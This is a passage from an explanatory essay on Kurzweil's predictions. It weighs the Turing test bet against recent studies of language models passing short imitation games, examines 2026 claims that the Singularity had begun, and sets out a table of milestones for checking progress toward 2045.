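Even these rules leave room for dispute, because a session has at least three trials and the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. If a computer imitated people so well that the judges ranked the four candidates at random, it would meet the ranking condition only 56 per cent of the time, because the people would be just as likely to rank highly. On that condition alone, it would have a 92 per cent chance of passing at least one of three trials, but only an 18 per cent chance of passing all three. The committee would need to settle how many passes are required before the final session in 2029.

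#### Have language models already passed?

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 games in which an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to pick the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used internet slang, and 36 per cent of the time without that role. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, so they could recognise a poor imitation.

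For Kurzweil to win the bet, a machine would have to pass a much harder test. Each interview under the bet's rules lasts two hours, 24 times as long as the longest game in Jones and Bergen's study, where the median game had eight messages. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* mentions a replication with fifteen-minute conversations, an eighth of the length the bet requires. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objects that fooling many people is different from fooling a trained judge. Jones and Bergen's data support him, since interrogators did best when they said something strange or used known tricks for derailing a language model. A prepared judge could do this for the full two hours.

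*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a machine. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and the judges could not decide in the other three. This is close to chance, but with so few games their true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

Nobody seems to have settled the bet yet. Kurzweil predicted a long period of dubious claims that a computer had passed the Turing test, and in 2014 he rejected one such claim, for a chatbot called Eugene Goostman. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about whether language models have passed and whether passing would show intelligence.

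Opinion has moved much closer to Kurzweil's date. In 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum, AI researchers and neuroscientists objected that his timetable was highly unrealistic. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, used the terms of Kurzweil's 2002 bet that a machine would pass the test by 2029 for a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The 525 forecasters who answered gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning, though this wasn't a survey of AI researchers. However, CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) notes that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, so a win in 2029 would settle less than it seemed likely to in 2002.

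### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several technology leaders said that the Singularity had already begun. Kahn reports that Elon Musk said so in January and Sam Altman agreed in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

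None of these people reported a merger. Clark quoted Vinge and meant that AI was speeding up science to a pace people would struggle to follow. The Collisons called the word "singularity" "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", and Stripe's evidence came from its own business. The number of companies incorporating through one of its products had more than doubled, and new sign-ups had risen by 50 per cent in a year. These are signs of a busy economy for new firms, so the Collisons were using the word more loosely than Vinge did.

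Musk and Altman have both said that people will eventually have to merge with machines, so they too treat the merger as still to come. Most of the speakers run or helped found AI companies, and have an interest in persuading investors that something extraordinary is happening. Kurzweil kept 2045 as his date in his 2024 book, so these announcements don't fulfil his forecast early or count against it.

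### How anyone could tell before 2045

In 2005, Arnold Kling asked on Econlib how anyone could know that the economy was on Kurzweil's path until it had almost reached the end. This is a real difficulty if one looks only at the size of the change, because a quantity that doubles every year for twenty years makes half its total gain in the final year.

But the same quantity completes half its doublings in the first ten years, so a logarithmic plot shows by then whether it is on schedule. Kling himself had suggested a suitable figure, writing that growth would have made worries about government debt trivial if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level. That requires growth of 8.4 per cent a year, so output per person should have risen by about half by 2010. In the United States it hardly changed over those five years, so observers could have seen by 2010 that the economy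 was not on that path. By 2025 output per person had risen by only about a third from its 2005 level.

The merger is harder to track because it depends on devices that don't exist yet, so there is no growth curve to follow. One of Kling's readers suggested looking for very rapid progress outside computing. For the merger, that means progress in connecting devices to neurons and using them safely in people. The table lists conditions that observers could check along the way.

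| Deadline | Condition | From Kurzweil's own text? | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test under the rules of the Kapor bet | Yes | Language models have passed only much shorter tests |
| 2030 | Researchers record 15,000 individual neurons at once in one person | No, calculated from the pace a merger would need | About 150 |
| 2032 | Doctors can use a working brain nanobot in patients | No, calculated from how fast transplants and heart surgery spread | No complete animal prototype |
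| 2033 | 1,000 dollars buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second | Yes, for the "early 2030s" | On course for about 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2035 | Remaining life expectancy rises by more than a year per calendar year | Yes | About a month per year for Americans aged 65 between 1990 and 2019 |
| End of 2039 | Nanobots connect some people's neocortex to computers in the cloud | Yes | Nobody has such a connection |
| 2045 | 1,000 dollars buys 10²⁶ calculations per second | Yes | On course to fall far short |
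| 2045 | At least 1,000 healthy people have the connection and think better with it than people using the same AI on a screen | No, added to separate a merger from the use of a tool | Nobody has such a connection |

Recording would have to reach 15,000 neurons by 2030 to be on course for one per cent of the cortex by 2040. If a merger needs fewer neurons, the target could be lower, but Kurzweil would have to say by how much, because he doesn't specify a number of neurons in his forecast.

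The last condition matters because a device in the brain might give a person nothing that a phone doesn't already provide. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the same AI and the same problems, then comparing their speed and accuracy. This would show whether the connection adds anything, though it couldn't verify Kurzweil's million-fold increase. The threshold of 1,000 people is arbitrary, but some threshold is necessary because Kurzweil holds that not everyone has to take part, and one volunteer would not be enough to mark a new epoch.

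These conditions test different things. A computer could pass the Turing test in 2029 even if nobody ever built a nanobot, and people could merge with machines without living any longer. The 2030 and 2032 deadlines are the most useful for judging the merger forecast, because they concern the brain and fall more than a decade before 2045. If they are missed, a merger by 2045 would still be possible, but the remaining steps would have to happen faster than any comparable medical technology has developed.

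The conditions for success would be most informative if Kurzweil said in advance how far each missed deadline would move his date for the Singularity. When he postponed routine nanobots from the 2020s to the 2030s, he kept that date at 2045.
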